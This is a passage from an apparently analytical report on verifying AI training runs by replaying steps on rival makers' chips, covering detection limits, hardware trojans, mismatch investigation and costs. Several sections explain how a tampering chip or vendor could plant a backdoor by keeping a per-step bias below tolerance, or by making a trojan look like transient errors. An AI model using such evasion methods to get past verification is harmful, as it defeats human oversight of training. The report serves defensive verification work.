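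One can also calculate limits without measuring any chips. For a sum of 10,000 terms, the worst-case limit is about 10,000 times the largest relative error of a single addition, and a limit that assumes random errors is about 400 times that error. The measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated limits in the two language models that Yao and colleagues tested.

The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew all the limits and altered intermediate results to try to change a model's prediction. The attacks never succeeded within the measured limits, but up to 59 per cent succeeded for one group of targets within the calculated worst-case limits. The measured limits also raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, though the true rate could still be 0.3 per cent, which would mean about nine false alarms in 3,000 checks.

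These results are encouraging, but they come from inference in 32-bit arithmetic. The calculated limits assume rounding to the nearest number, which NVIDIA's matrix units don't do. Each attacker also had only one pass through the model to change one prediction. Someone tampering with training has a million steps, each starting from the result of the last.

### A small push at every step

Suppose the honest difference between two chips has a spread of s per step and averages zero, and a tampered chip adds a bias b in the same direction each time. After T steps,

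accumulated honest difference ≈ s × √T

accumulated bias = b × T

The honest differences partly cancel over many steps, while the bias keeps adding up. If b is 0.01s, the total bias overtakes the total honest difference after 10,000 steps. After a million steps, the bias adds up to 10,000s and the honest differences to about 1,000s.

This bias is almost undetectable at any single step. A checker who recomputed all million steps with a tolerance of 3s would expect about 2,700 alarms from an untampered chip and 2,701 from the tampered one. The checker also never sees the accumulated bias of 10,000s, because each check restarts from the trainer's own checkpoint.

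Averaging many differences is a better approach. The average over n steps has a standard error (the typical size of its random part) of s/√n. For the bias to be three standard errors, the checker needs

n = (3s / b)² = (3 / 0.01)² = 90,000 steps

This is 9 per cent of the run, or 30 times the 3,000 steps in the earlier spot-check example. Replaying longer stretches doesn't reduce the number of steps. A stretch of 100 steps contains 100 times the bias of a single step and only ten times the honest spread, but the checker gets a hundredth as many stretches for the same work, so the two effects cancel out.

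The figure of 90,000 also assumes that the checker knows which weights the bias moves and in which direction. Without that knowledge, a checker would have to test every weight. In a model with a billion weights, about 2.7 million would exceed three standard errors by chance. A threshold of seven standard errors would remove nearly all of these false alarms, but finding a bias in a single weight would then take 490,000 steps. If the bias combines small changes to many weights, a general test for any non-zero average would need more than a billion steps, and the run has only a million.

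The calculation makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that honest errors at different steps are independent. If they tend to repeat, they accumulate faster than the square root of the number of steps, and the checker needs more samples. The second is that later training doesn't correct the bias. In the one-weight model, each step shrinks an existing difference to 0.82 of its size, so a bias of b per step would level off at b / 0.18, or about 5.6b, and do little harm. A backdoor is presumably harder for later training to remove, because ordinary training data rarely trigger it and so produce few updates that would undo it.

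Chips that haven't been tampered with can also produce biased errors, as with NVIDIA's truncation, and rounding to nearest doesn't always prevent this. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces a training failure to an attention routine in bfloat16 whose rounding errors were consistently biased in one direction. The errors accumulated until training broke down, so a bias as small as a rounding error can matter over a long run. A steady bias alone therefore doesn't prove tampering. To subtract the bias caused by ordinary rounding, a checker would need an accurate model of how the other chip rounds, which is most of what an emulator requires.

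### Looking for patterns in the differences

Some tests use more than the size of a difference. In DiFR, more than 98 per cent of tokens match when the checker and the original run share random numbers. Where tokens differ, DiFR measures how much higher the checker's model scored its own token than the recorded one. A small gap suggests rounding, while a large one suggests that something else has changed. Averaging this gap over 300 tokens was enough to detect a model with weights reduced to four bits. Emphasising the few largest gaps worked better for rare faults.

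They also tested short numerical fingerprints of the model's internal values, which reveal more than the tokens do. Different hardware again made detection harder. To detect one subtle loss of precision reliably, the checker needed about 0.28 bytes of fingerprint per token when both sides used an H200, but 7.25 bytes when the provider used an A100.

Cankaya's *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* (2025) sorts changes by whether a checker can still detect them on a different type of chip. The checker could still detect a different model, input, attention algorithm or method of compressing the weights. It could detect a different reduction order, for example from splitting the work among more chips, only on identical hardware, because ordinary differences between chip types otherwise masked the change.

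In later tests, Cankaya found that number formats caused the most disagreement, followed in rough order by the attention routine, the type of chip, and then batch size and the division of work among chips. This fits the earlier finding, since the changes that stayed visible are the ones that rank above the type of chip. Tampering would also be hidden if its effect were no larger than that of adding numbers in a different order.

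The DiFR and Cankaya results all concern inference on NVIDIA chips. For training on chips from different makers, a checker might look for differences that depend on the meaning of the data. Rounding errors should not shift in a consistent direction whenever a batch mentions a particular government, so the checker could compare training steps that use such batches with the rest. But this requires guessing what the attacker wants, and a trojan could respond to some other pattern.

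### Where the results have to match exactly

Cankaya concludes that statistical checks can limit the room for hidden changes but can't eliminate it. *Hawkeye* similarly objects that treating hardware differences as small enough to ignore gives no formal guarantee against someone who exploits them deliberately. Forged logs could pass the 2021 replay scheme, which relied on a tolerance. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), Möller, Imgrund and colleagues made image classifiers behave differently on different NVIDIA GPUs.

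A tolerance is enough to find a broken chip, the wrong data or an undeclared drop in precision. Guarding against a chip vendor who knows the limit and can tamper at every step requires at least part of the check to be exact.

An exact check can detect a small bias from one affected operation, rather than 90,000 samples, because any bias has to change some bits. A checker could therefore compare whole steps within a tolerance on the rival's fast chips, then use a slow emulator to recompute a few randomly chosen operations bit for bit. The trainer would have to commit to the results of individual operations, as in dispute checking. If a trojan altered 1 per cent of the operations, 300 exact checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one altered operation, however small the change.

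## What do agreement and disagreement between rival chips prove?

If an NVIDIA chip and a Huawei chip run the same training step from the same checkpoint and get the same weights, either both computed the step correctly or both went wrong in the same way. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) has the same loophole, but a compiler's binary doesn't change after the test, so one match covers every program it will ever compile. In training, the chip may do something else with the next batch, so a match covers only the step that was checked. To prove that the finished weights follow from the declared code and data, a checker would have to recompute every step and get identical bits each time.

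Even that would leave several ways to corrupt the model. If someone has added examples of insecure code to the training data, both chips will train on them and their results will match. Their results will also match if the training code has a flaw, since both chips run the same code. Committing to the data beforehand only prevents later changes to it.

Tampering can also happen between the agreed data and the chip. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that finds faults in large training runs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. They note that the programs that load and store training data can supply wrong or reordered batches that look valid. A checker that accepts such a batch from the trainer would confirm a step that should never have taken place. The checker should therefore also rebuild the batch from the agreed raw data for each step it samples.

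Finally, someone could alter the weights after the check. Comparing the released model's hash with the last checkpoint's would expose a doctored file. It wouldn't expose a chip that changes the model while running it, like the trojan in *Evil from Within*. To catch that, the partners would also have to cross-check the model's outputs during use.

### Would two makers' chips go wrong in the same way?

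Engineers have long used a similar argument to make software more reliable. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and a voting program picks the majority output. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether failures are independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly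 tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, we would expect at least two to fail together in only about 126 cases.

About half of the faults turned up in more than one program, and these shared faults always appeared in programs from both universities. For example, a program can test whether three radar points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot to check for 180.

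Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's methods had been too casual and that stricter development and testing would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they could find no test of independence in the critics' own experiments. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since run such a test on 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

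The reply also shows that voting reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for a group of three, a factor of about 18. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen by a factor of more than 600.

One critic's objection, that simultaneous failures are harmless unless the wrong answers are the same, matters more for chips than it did for missiles. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which can't produce an answer has also failed, which is true of a system that has to keep working. In a cross-check, however, two chips that go wrong in different ways produce a mismatch, which is what the checker is looking for. Two unrelated errors would hardly ever produce the same wrong values for billions of weights, but a common cause, such as a library that both sides use, could.

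AI-written software could be one such cause. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs that AI coding agents had written in three languages. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. If two chipmakers use similar AI models to write their kernels, both sets of kernels could contain the same bug.

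No practical number of tests could rule out such bugs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming failures are independent when the acceptable failure rate is extremely low.

All of this concerns accidents. With sabotage, what matters is whether one attacker can reach both chips.

### What rival chips have in common

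An attacker could tamper with several vendors' chips at the factory, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the main accelerators of NVIDIA, AMD and Google. Huawei lost access to TSMC under American export rules in 2020 and now relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although analysts who took apart its Ascend 910B and 910C found silicon made by TSMC. Tampering during manufacturing can also be hard to detect. Cankaya cites a trojan that researchers made by changing only the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts. It adds no circuitry and doesn't change the layout, so it would be difficult to find even with an electron microscope.

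The makers' suppliers of memory and design tools overlap too. All four makers have used high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix or Samsung in South Korea, though Huawei announced in 2025 that its Ascend 950 would use memory of its own. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate chip-design software. They also license ready-made circuits, such as those that connect a chip to its memory. Huawei has been replacing American design tools because of US restrictions. Makers rarely disclose which licensed circuits their accelerators contain, so outsiders can't fully trace this overlap.

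There is more overlap in the software. PyTorch runs on all four makers' chips, and NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei all build their compilers on LLVM, an open-source compiler project. Much of AMD's version of PyTorch is automatically translated from code written for NVIDIA's chips, so a flaw in that code may carry over.

Such flaws can go unnoticed for years. Zhou and colleagues traced a failed training run to a PyTorch routine that computes gradients for a model's word representations. Under rare conditions, the order in which parallel threads finished could corrupt a few numbers. The bug had been there for seven years. It was accidental, but a deliberate flaw in widely used code might survive as long.

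Cross-checking NVIDIA chips against AMD chips is therefore weaker evidence than the companies' rivalry suggests. Checking them against Huawei chips is stronger evidence, but Huawei's arithmetic is among the least understood, so this most independent check is also one of the hardest to make exact.

A check still has some value when both chips depend on the same supplier. An attacker at TSMC would need two trojans, one in each design, that respond to the same data and change the weights in the same way. If the checker uses an emulator, the second trojan would also have to recognise a matrix multiplication in a long series of integer operations, which is presumably much harder than altering the output of a matrix unit. Shared open-source software is less of a problem than shared closed software, because both sides can read it and use DDC to test the compilers that build it.

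### Diversity as a defence

Aircraft designers have combined chips from different makers as a safeguard for decades. The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with one processor from Intel, one from Motorola and one from AMD. The processors all run the same source code, translated by different compilers. This closely resembles a cross-check of training and has the same limit, since a mistake in the source code affects every processor. But Boeing was guarding against accidents, while a cross-check of training may also face an attacker, who can look for whatever the processors have in common.

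Security researchers try to avoid shared weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Cankaya draws on N-variant systems, which run deliberately altered versions of one program side by side and release an output only when the versions agree. For example, two versions can keep their data in memory ranges that don't overlap, so an attack that relies on a particular memory address can work in one version but not in both. Knight and Leveson had similarly recommended that engineers study how programs fail together and design those failures out, rather than relying on chance to make programs different.

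This suggests deliberately altering the second computation in a cross-check. The checker could shuffle the rows of a matrix before multiplying and restore the order afterwards, or divide the work into different blocks. A trojan triggered by a certain arrangement of numbers might then not activate. With an emulator, the correct result would stay the same to the last bit.

SAFER PATH applies the idea to hardware that may contain trojans. As Cankaya describes it, a small trusted device directs a program's execution across banks of untrusted commercial processors. The design's security depends on those processors being physically different, but the prototype used 30 identical cores on a single chip. It showed that the mechanism works but did not test whether using different processors stops a trojan.

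In 2017, Mavroudis and colleagues built a cryptographic device from more than a hundred commercial security chips, on the assumption that some were malicious. The device splits each secret key among a group of chips, so an attacker has to control every chip in the group to steal or use the key. One uncompromised chip is also enough to spoil an attack on a cross-check, but it does so only by producing a disagreement, which somebody then has to interpret.

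### Which chip is wrong?

A mismatch doesn't show which of the two chips is at fault. The checker's chip might be the defective or doctored one, and a checker who wants to delay a rival's training has a motive to report mismatches that never happened.

When two makers' chips disagree, a third maker's chip can break the tie, but the majority may still be wrong. If NVIDIA's and AMD's chips agree but Huawei's differs, the cause may be a fault in Huawei's chip or a corrupted library that the other two share. Investigators can get better evidence by tracing the mismatch to one operation and computing the correct result with an emulator on an ordinary processor. Researchers build emulators by observing real chips, so an emulator could in principle copy a trojan's behaviour along with the chip's normal arithmetic. However, a trojan with a rare trigger would probably stay inactive during the researchers'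 tests.

Most mismatches will probably have innocent causes. One is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Meta reported in 2024 that such errors had interrupted the training of its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs six times in 54 days. Google said it expected such errors to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two.

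Vendors' health checks miss some faulty machines. At ByteDance, Zhou and colleagues found 21 machines that had passed these checks but were silently corrupting data. They don't give the total number of machines, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. In a separate case, a single wrong bit sent one token to the wrong part of a model. The error showed up only about 30 operations later, when the shapes of two arrays didn't match, and engineers took 14 days to find the cause.

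A random spot-check would seldom find one-off errors. If six errors each spoiled one step in a run of a million, a checker who replayed 3,000 steps would have less than a 2 per cent chance of hitting any of them. But the checker is as likely to catch a machine that stays defective as to catch an attacker who tampers equally often.

Software faults on one maker's platform can look even more like sabotage, because they occur on every chip of that type. In August and September 2025, three bugs made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and requires the versions to be equivalent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one bug sent requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, this affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The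 other two bugs occurred only on TPUs. A wrong setting corrupted some of the models' text, and a hidden error in Google's compiler affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic explains that a mismatch in arithmetic precision had hidden the compiler error. Parts of the TPU program used 16-bit arithmetic and others 32-bit. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024, and removing it exposed the error. Anthropic's quality tests missed the faults, and its privacy rules slowed the diagnosis by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

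These faults occurred in running finished models, but Google's compiler also translates training code. A checker with GPUs could have found a repeatable error that appeared only on one maker's chips and only under certain conditions. A trojan in the vendor's software would look the same. Anthropic was investigating its own systems, but rival states would have to do the same work while keeping their code and data from each other.

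### Tracing a mismatch

Because most causes are harmless, it makes sense to begin with the cheapest tests and call in other parties only when those fail:

1. Compare the records. Wrong software versions, settings or number formats can explain a mismatch without any fault in the chips.
2. Repeat the step on the same two chips. If the mismatch disappears, the cause was probably a one-off error or a kernel whose result depends on timing.
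3. Repeat it on other chips of the same models. If only one of the original chips gives the odd result, that chip is defective or someone has doctored it.
4. Run the step on a third maker's chip and see which side it supports.
5. Find the first operation where the results differ, and compute it with an emulator.

From the second test onward, the investigators should run each test on both the checker's chips and the trainer's. They should also preserve the original machines, since a trainer could otherwise replace a doctored chip and blame a temporary fault.

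The fifth test can be fast if both runs use the same arithmetic. OpGuard takes a short fingerprint of the numbers entering and leaving each main operation, then finds the first fingerprint that differs between the runs. In 11 cases with reliable records, engineers had taken four hours to 14 days to find the cause, but with OpGuard they needed 5 to 30 minutes. On a new model or type of hardware, the system usually flags two to ten harmless differences at first, such as in unused padding at the end of an array. Engineers can recognise each one in a few minutes and tell the system to ignore it.

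A tolerance makes the search for a fault much less precise. When Zhou and colleagues stopped controlling the sources of harmless variation and allowed differences of up to 0.001, they could pinpoint the faulty operation in only 7 of 20 cases. In their tests, TTrace, Jiang and colleagues' method for comparing numbers within a tolerance, detected 11 of the 20 faults but narrowed them down only to about 46 kernels on average. Investigators comparing chips that round differently would therefore need an emulator, or would have to give both chips identical inputs for every operation.

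Measuring a fault can also make it disappear. When engineers used a version of OpGuard that forced the chips to wait for each other, they could no longer reproduce four of the 20 bugs, because the waiting changed the timing that caused them. So failing to reproduce a mismatch is weak evidence that it was a transient error.

Finding the operation doesn't establish intent. A bug and a trojan can both be repeatable, limited to one type of chip and triggered only by unusual data. Investigators can look at what triggers the error and who would benefit from it. An error that occurs only with arrays of a certain size is probably a bug, while one that occurs only when the chip processes texts about a particular government is hard to explain as an accident. But a careful attacker would choose a trigger that makes the trojan look like a bug.

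### How false alarms protect a cheat

An unexplained mismatch is weaker evidence of tampering the more often honest runs produce one. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a state tampers with a run, and the check detects tampering 95 per cent of the time. If half of all honest runs also produce an unexplained mismatch, finding one raises the probability of tampering only from 1 to about 2 per cent. If only 1 per cent of honest runs do, the probability rises to 49 per cent. Explaining innocent mismatches can therefore strengthen the evidence far more than replaying extra steps.

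Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the checker treated every technical fault as cheating, and cites the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of what ambiguous evidence can lead to. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical. The two sides should also agree on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends in a finding of error or malice. A trainer that can't supply data matching its own commitment fails the check without any such investigation, so it can't excuse itself by claiming to have lost the files.

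An attacker might still build a trojan that acts only occasionally, so that its effects disappear when the computation is repeated and look like temporary hardware errors. A limit on unexplained mismatches would help against such trojans, though Cankaya proposes it because a malicious checking device could leak secrets one bit at a time by failing on purpose. If untampered hardware produces an average of two unexplained mismatches per run, ten or more would occur by chance only about once in 20,000 runs. A patient attacker could stay below the limit, but could then tamper with fewer steps.

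Some systems can act on a disagreement without determining which program is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two different programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and the crew can land without it. On part of the Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

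Similarly, after a mismatch in training, the partners can return to the last checkpoint before the disputed step and repeat the training from there on chips that agree. An attacker then loses whatever the tampering achieved in that step and in later steps that built on it, even if nobody can prove that the mismatch was deliberate.

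## What would cross-checking cost?

Cross-checking has four costs: the checker's recomputation of training steps, storage for the states from which replays start, engineering work to get the training code running on a second maker's chips, and any slowdown needed to make the trainer's own run repeatable. Recomputation is fairly cheap for a spot-check, but storage and slower training can cost far more if the partners plan them badly.

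Suppose a trainer uses 50,000 of NVIDIA's B300 chips for 100 days to train a model with a trillion weights. The run has a million steps, so each takes 8.64 seconds. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the price of each chip at roughly $40,000, so the chips alone cost $2 billion. The checker wants to replay 3,000 random steps on Huawei's Ascend chips, which would give it a 95 per cent chance of catching an attack that alters 1,000 steps.

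### Recomputing the steps

Replaying 3,000 steps out of a million takes 0.3 per cent of the original computation. If the second platform needs three times as much machine time per step, the replay takes 0.9 per cent of the original run's machine time. Three is roughly the ratio between the rated performance of NVIDIA's B300 and that of Huawei's Ascend 910C. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates the B300 at about 2.5 times NVIDIA's older H100, and the Ascend 910C at about 0.76 times.

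The gap is probably wider in a real training run, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that a GB300 (a B300 paired with NVIDIA's own processor) does eight to ten times as much training as a 910C or the newer Ascend 950DT. At that ratio, the replays would occupy 1,200 to 1,500 Ascend chips for all 100 days.

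Even one training step needs enough memory for the whole model, so a checker with a small budget can't buy ten chips and wait longer. In a common arrangement, each weight takes up 16 bytes during training: 2 for the 16-bit copy used in multiplications, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy that the optimizer updates, and 8 for Adam's two running averages. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs 16 terabytes. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so this data alone fills 125 chips, leaving no room for the results of the forward pass.

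Moving part of the training state to the host computer's memory is possible but slow. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a 100-billion-weight model on four makes of chip, which it doesn't name. One was at least 1.5 times as fast as NVIDIA's A100 by its specifications, but it had only 32 gigabytes of memory and had to use the host's as well. It processed less text per second than two chips that had two and three times its memory, though both were slower than an A100.

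Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips into one machine, would be a sensible minimum. With 910C chips, it has about 49 terabytes of memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that chip prices leave out the substantial cost of servers, networks and buildings, so the cost of a whole data centre is a better guide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capital cost of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at $6.4 billion, and Cottier and Bye estimate that about 113,000 Ascend chips are running there. That comes to about $57,000 per chip.

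At that price, one CloudMatrix costs about $22 million. It would take nearly three hours to replay a step, so it could replay about 850 steps in the 100 days. Four of them, for about $87 million, could replay all 3,000. They could then check other runs for years, so the purchase price overstates the cost of a single check.

### Storing the starting points

Saving the full state after every step would take 16 exabytes (16 million terabytes), or $800 million worth of disks at $50 a terabyte. Saving it every 1,000 steps would take 16 petabytes, or $800,000 worth of disks, and the trainer would save some of these checkpoints anyway in case of a crash.

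The saving is smaller than it looks, though. If the checker draws step 5,500, it needs the state just before that step, and the nearest one on disk is from step 5,000. The trainer has to rerun 499 steps on its own chips to recreate the missing state. If those chips don't give repeatable results, the recreated state won't match the hash the trainer committed to, and an honest trainer will fail the check.

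Even with repeatable chips, the trainer would have to repeat much of the training. With 3,000 steps drawn at random, each stretch of 1,000 steps contains three of them on average, and the trainer has to rerun each stretch from its start to the last step drawn in it. These reruns would take about 68 per cent of the computation used in the original training, compared with 0.3 per cent for the checker's own work.

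The checker could instead replay whole stretches between saved checkpoints, which needs no reruns by the trainer. But replaying 3,000 steps would then cover only three of the thousand stretches. An attacker who put all 1,000 altered steps into one stretch would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being caught, compared with 95 per cent when the checker draws single steps. Rounding differences could also grow over the 1,000 steps of each stretch.

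Drawing each challenge soon after the commitment takes much less storage. The trainer keeps the state from before the latest step in memory, commits to the result, and waits to learn whether the checker will challenge that step. If not, it discards the old state. Spread evenly over 50,000 chips, one state takes up 320 megabytes per chip, a small fraction of the B300's roughly 288 gigabytes. The trainer writes only the 3,000 drawn states to disk and can delete each one once it has passed. A queue of ten states takes up 160 terabytes, a hundredth of the 16 petabytes.

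This arrangement works even if the trainer's chips don't give repeatable results, because nobody has to recreate a state. Writing the states out shouldn't delay training much. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on a 560-billion-weight model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, reports that training paused for two to four seconds at each checkpoint, because most of the saving happens in the background. At that rate, saving 3,000 states would pause training for about two to three hours in 100 days.

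The random draw has to be fast. Nguyen and colleagues take theirs from the next block in a blockchain. If blocks arrive every ten minutes, the trainer would have to hold about 70 states at once while it waited for the draw. That is 22 gigabytes per chip, which might be too much for a run that already fills the chips' memory. A small random-number device that both sides trust would avoid this problem. Sending the drawn states to the checker's machines would then take an average of 44 gigabits per second, less than a quarter of the network capacity that each accelerator had in Meituan's cluster.

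### Slower training

Slowing the trainer's whole run by 1 per cent uses as much computation as 10,000 steps, more than three times the number the checker wants to replay. In tests, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long with rounding logs. At that rate, the trainer would need 20 to 40 more days, or 10,000 to 20,000 more chips to finish on schedule.

Making the trainer's own chips repeatable need not slow training nearly so much. For LongCat-Flash, Meituan's engineers fixed the order of every calculation and data exchange across tens of thousands of accelerators, so that rerunning any step gave the same loss to the last bit. At first, they used the standard ordered version of an operation that adds up contributions to the gradients, which ran up to 50 times slower than the unordered version because a single part of the chip did all the work. They matched the unordered version's speed by dividing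 the additions among all parts of the chip in a fixed pattern. The gradient calculation for attention stayed about 5 per cent slower. The report gives no figure for the whole run, but the overall slowdown was presumably smaller, since attention is only part of the work.

The same engineers had the chips occasionally repeat the attention calculation and compare the bits, to catch faulty hardware. They could adjust how often this happened, and so how much overhead it added. Developers evidently accept some overhead for repeatability and recomputation even when nobody suspects sabotage.

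### A second software stack

The checker also needs software that runs the same training step on different chips. Tang and colleagues built a layer that lets PyTorch code run on all four of their makes of chip after the user adds one line. For this to work, each maker's library has to carry out more than 300 standardised operations in the same way. The team first compared each operation across the chips and corrected the differences, then compared whole models.

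For the final test, they trained a 20-billion-weight model for 300 steps on each make of chip and compared the loss with that of an A100 at every step. The average difference ranged from 0.39 to 1.22 per cent, and they accepted anything below 1.5 per cent. That limit is tight enough to show that the port works, but far too loose for a security check. If the loss is 2, a difference of 1.5 per cent is 0.03. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* describes versions of the same operations that gave losses within 0.001 of each other, but models whose benchmark scores differed by more than five percentage points.

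Tang and colleagues then trained one 100-billion-weight model on 1,024 chips, 256 of each make. With a batch four times the usual size, the mixed cluster processed 104 per cent as much text per second as the four groups combined had when run separately. The figure could exceed 100 per cent because the software assigned the layers that needed the most memory to the chips that had the most. With the usual batch size, the figure fell to 77 per cent.

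This kind of mixed training can't replace a cross-check, because each make of chip handled different layers and none recomputed another's work. A trojan in any of the four makes could have corrupted the model. But the tools for capturing an operation's inputs and comparing its outputs across makes are the ones a checker would need.

Some developers have already paid for a second stack. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds et al., 2026) cites public reports linking both Anthropic and OpenAI to NVIDIA chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Amazon trained its Nova Pro model on Trainium and NVIDIA chips. For these companies, replaying a few steps on another platform would take only modest extra work. Before porting a training run, an outside checker would have to find out what hardware it used, and there is no indication of this for more than 40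 per cent of the 4,000 most downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

Large-scale training on Chinese chips has also moved beyond experiments. Meituan trained *LongCat-2.0*, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 35 trillion tokens without NVIDIA hardware and without ever having to return to an earlier checkpoint. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* puts the cluster at more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Meituan hasn't named the chip, but Cunningham infers from its limited memory that it was probably Huawei's Ascend 910B or something similar. He estimates that the run took about a month.

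The evidence on DeepSeek is weaker. According to press reports, DeepSeek trained its V4 model partly on Huawei chips, but Cunningham finds nothing to establish that it used them for pre-training, the most expensive part. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented, so porting to Ascend probably still takes a strong engineering team. Neither Meituan nor Tang and colleagues report what the engineering cost.

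No one appears to have published a replay of a large training run on another maker's chips to look for tampering. Any estimate of what a second stack would cost for this purpose is therefore a guess based on projects that had other aims and did not require results to match as closely.

### Are there enough chips?

Enough non-NVIDIA chips exist to duplicate the example run, but few are for sale to a checker. The trainer's 50,000 chips equal about 125,000 H100s on paper. By the same measure, Voronoi's *Ranked* puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 976,000 H100 equivalents from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. Duplicating the run would take about an eighth of Google's shipments for that quarter, or nearly all of Huawei's. Epoch AI (2026) assigns Google's and Amazon's chips to the companies themselves, most of AMD's to Meta and Microsoft, and all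 of Huawei's to Chinese customers.

Huawei also has fewer chips to spare than any other maker. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026, which together will have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of NVIDIA's output. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September the company shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded supply. A checker outside China might struggle to buy even the four CloudMatrix machines.

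A Chinese checker could only spot-check the largest American training runs. The Horinger site is among the largest in China, but Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If a training run took 100 days on Colossus 2, repeating it at Horinger would take nearly four years, even if Horinger's chips reached their rated performance. Replaying 0.3 per cent of the run would take about four days at that performance, or less than two weeks at a third of it.

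American checkers could easily recompute every step of a Chinese training run. Cunningham estimates that a model the size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would take about 49 days to train on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and about five days on the same number of GB300s. Because of this gap, Chinese checkers could recompute only a sample of the steps in an American run.

### What each kind of check is worth

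Emulation on ordinary processors is the cheapest check if it covers only single operations. At the speed of *Hawkeye*'s program, one desktop computer can emulate 300 large matrix products in less than five hours. Six desktops could check 300 products in each of the 3,000 drawn steps over the 100 days. Emulating 3,000 whole steps of DeepSeek's smaller V4 model in the same time would take about 700,000 such computers, which would cost $1.4 billion at $2,000 each.

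The prices for the example run compare like this:

| Check | Hardware | Rough price | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulating 900,000 single operations | 6 desktop computers | $12,000 | A small bias in many operations, or a dispute over one result |
| Replaying 850 steps | 384 Ascend chips | $22 million | Broken chips, software faults, and attacks on several thousand steps |
| Replaying 3,000 steps | 1,536 Ascend chips | $87 million | Attacks on about 1,000 steps or more |
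| Replaying every step | 400,000 to 500,000 Ascend chips | $23 billion to $28 billion | Attacks on a handful of steps |

The $12,000 for emulation doesn't include salaries for the engineers who build the emulator and update it for each new chip and software version, which would far exceed the cost of the computers. But partners who already have an emulator have little reason not to use it.

A single CloudMatrix may be enough for deterrence. With 850 replays, the checker has a 57 per cent chance of catching an attack that alters 1,000 steps. If a 10 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter the attacker, 850 replays would deter any attack that alters more than about 125 steps, as long as the changes exceed the tolerance.

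Full duplication on Ascend chips would cost more than ten times as much as the trainer's own chips and draw 600 to 750 megawatts. Only states that fear an attack on very few steps, and expect enormous damage from it, would have reason to pay for full duplication. Even they would waste much of the money as long as the comparison needs a tolerance. Partners worried mainly about a few altered steps near the end of training could replay all of the last 10,000 steps for about $290 million.

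## Can rival states' chips be used together under export controls without exposing the model?

Recomputing a training step on a second maker's chips requires having those chips and the model in one place. Export controls limit where the chips can go, and a state that sends its model to a rival exposes the model. American and Chinese partners face both problems, and the arrangements that best protect the model tend to require the most export permission for the chips.

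### American chips for Chinese companies

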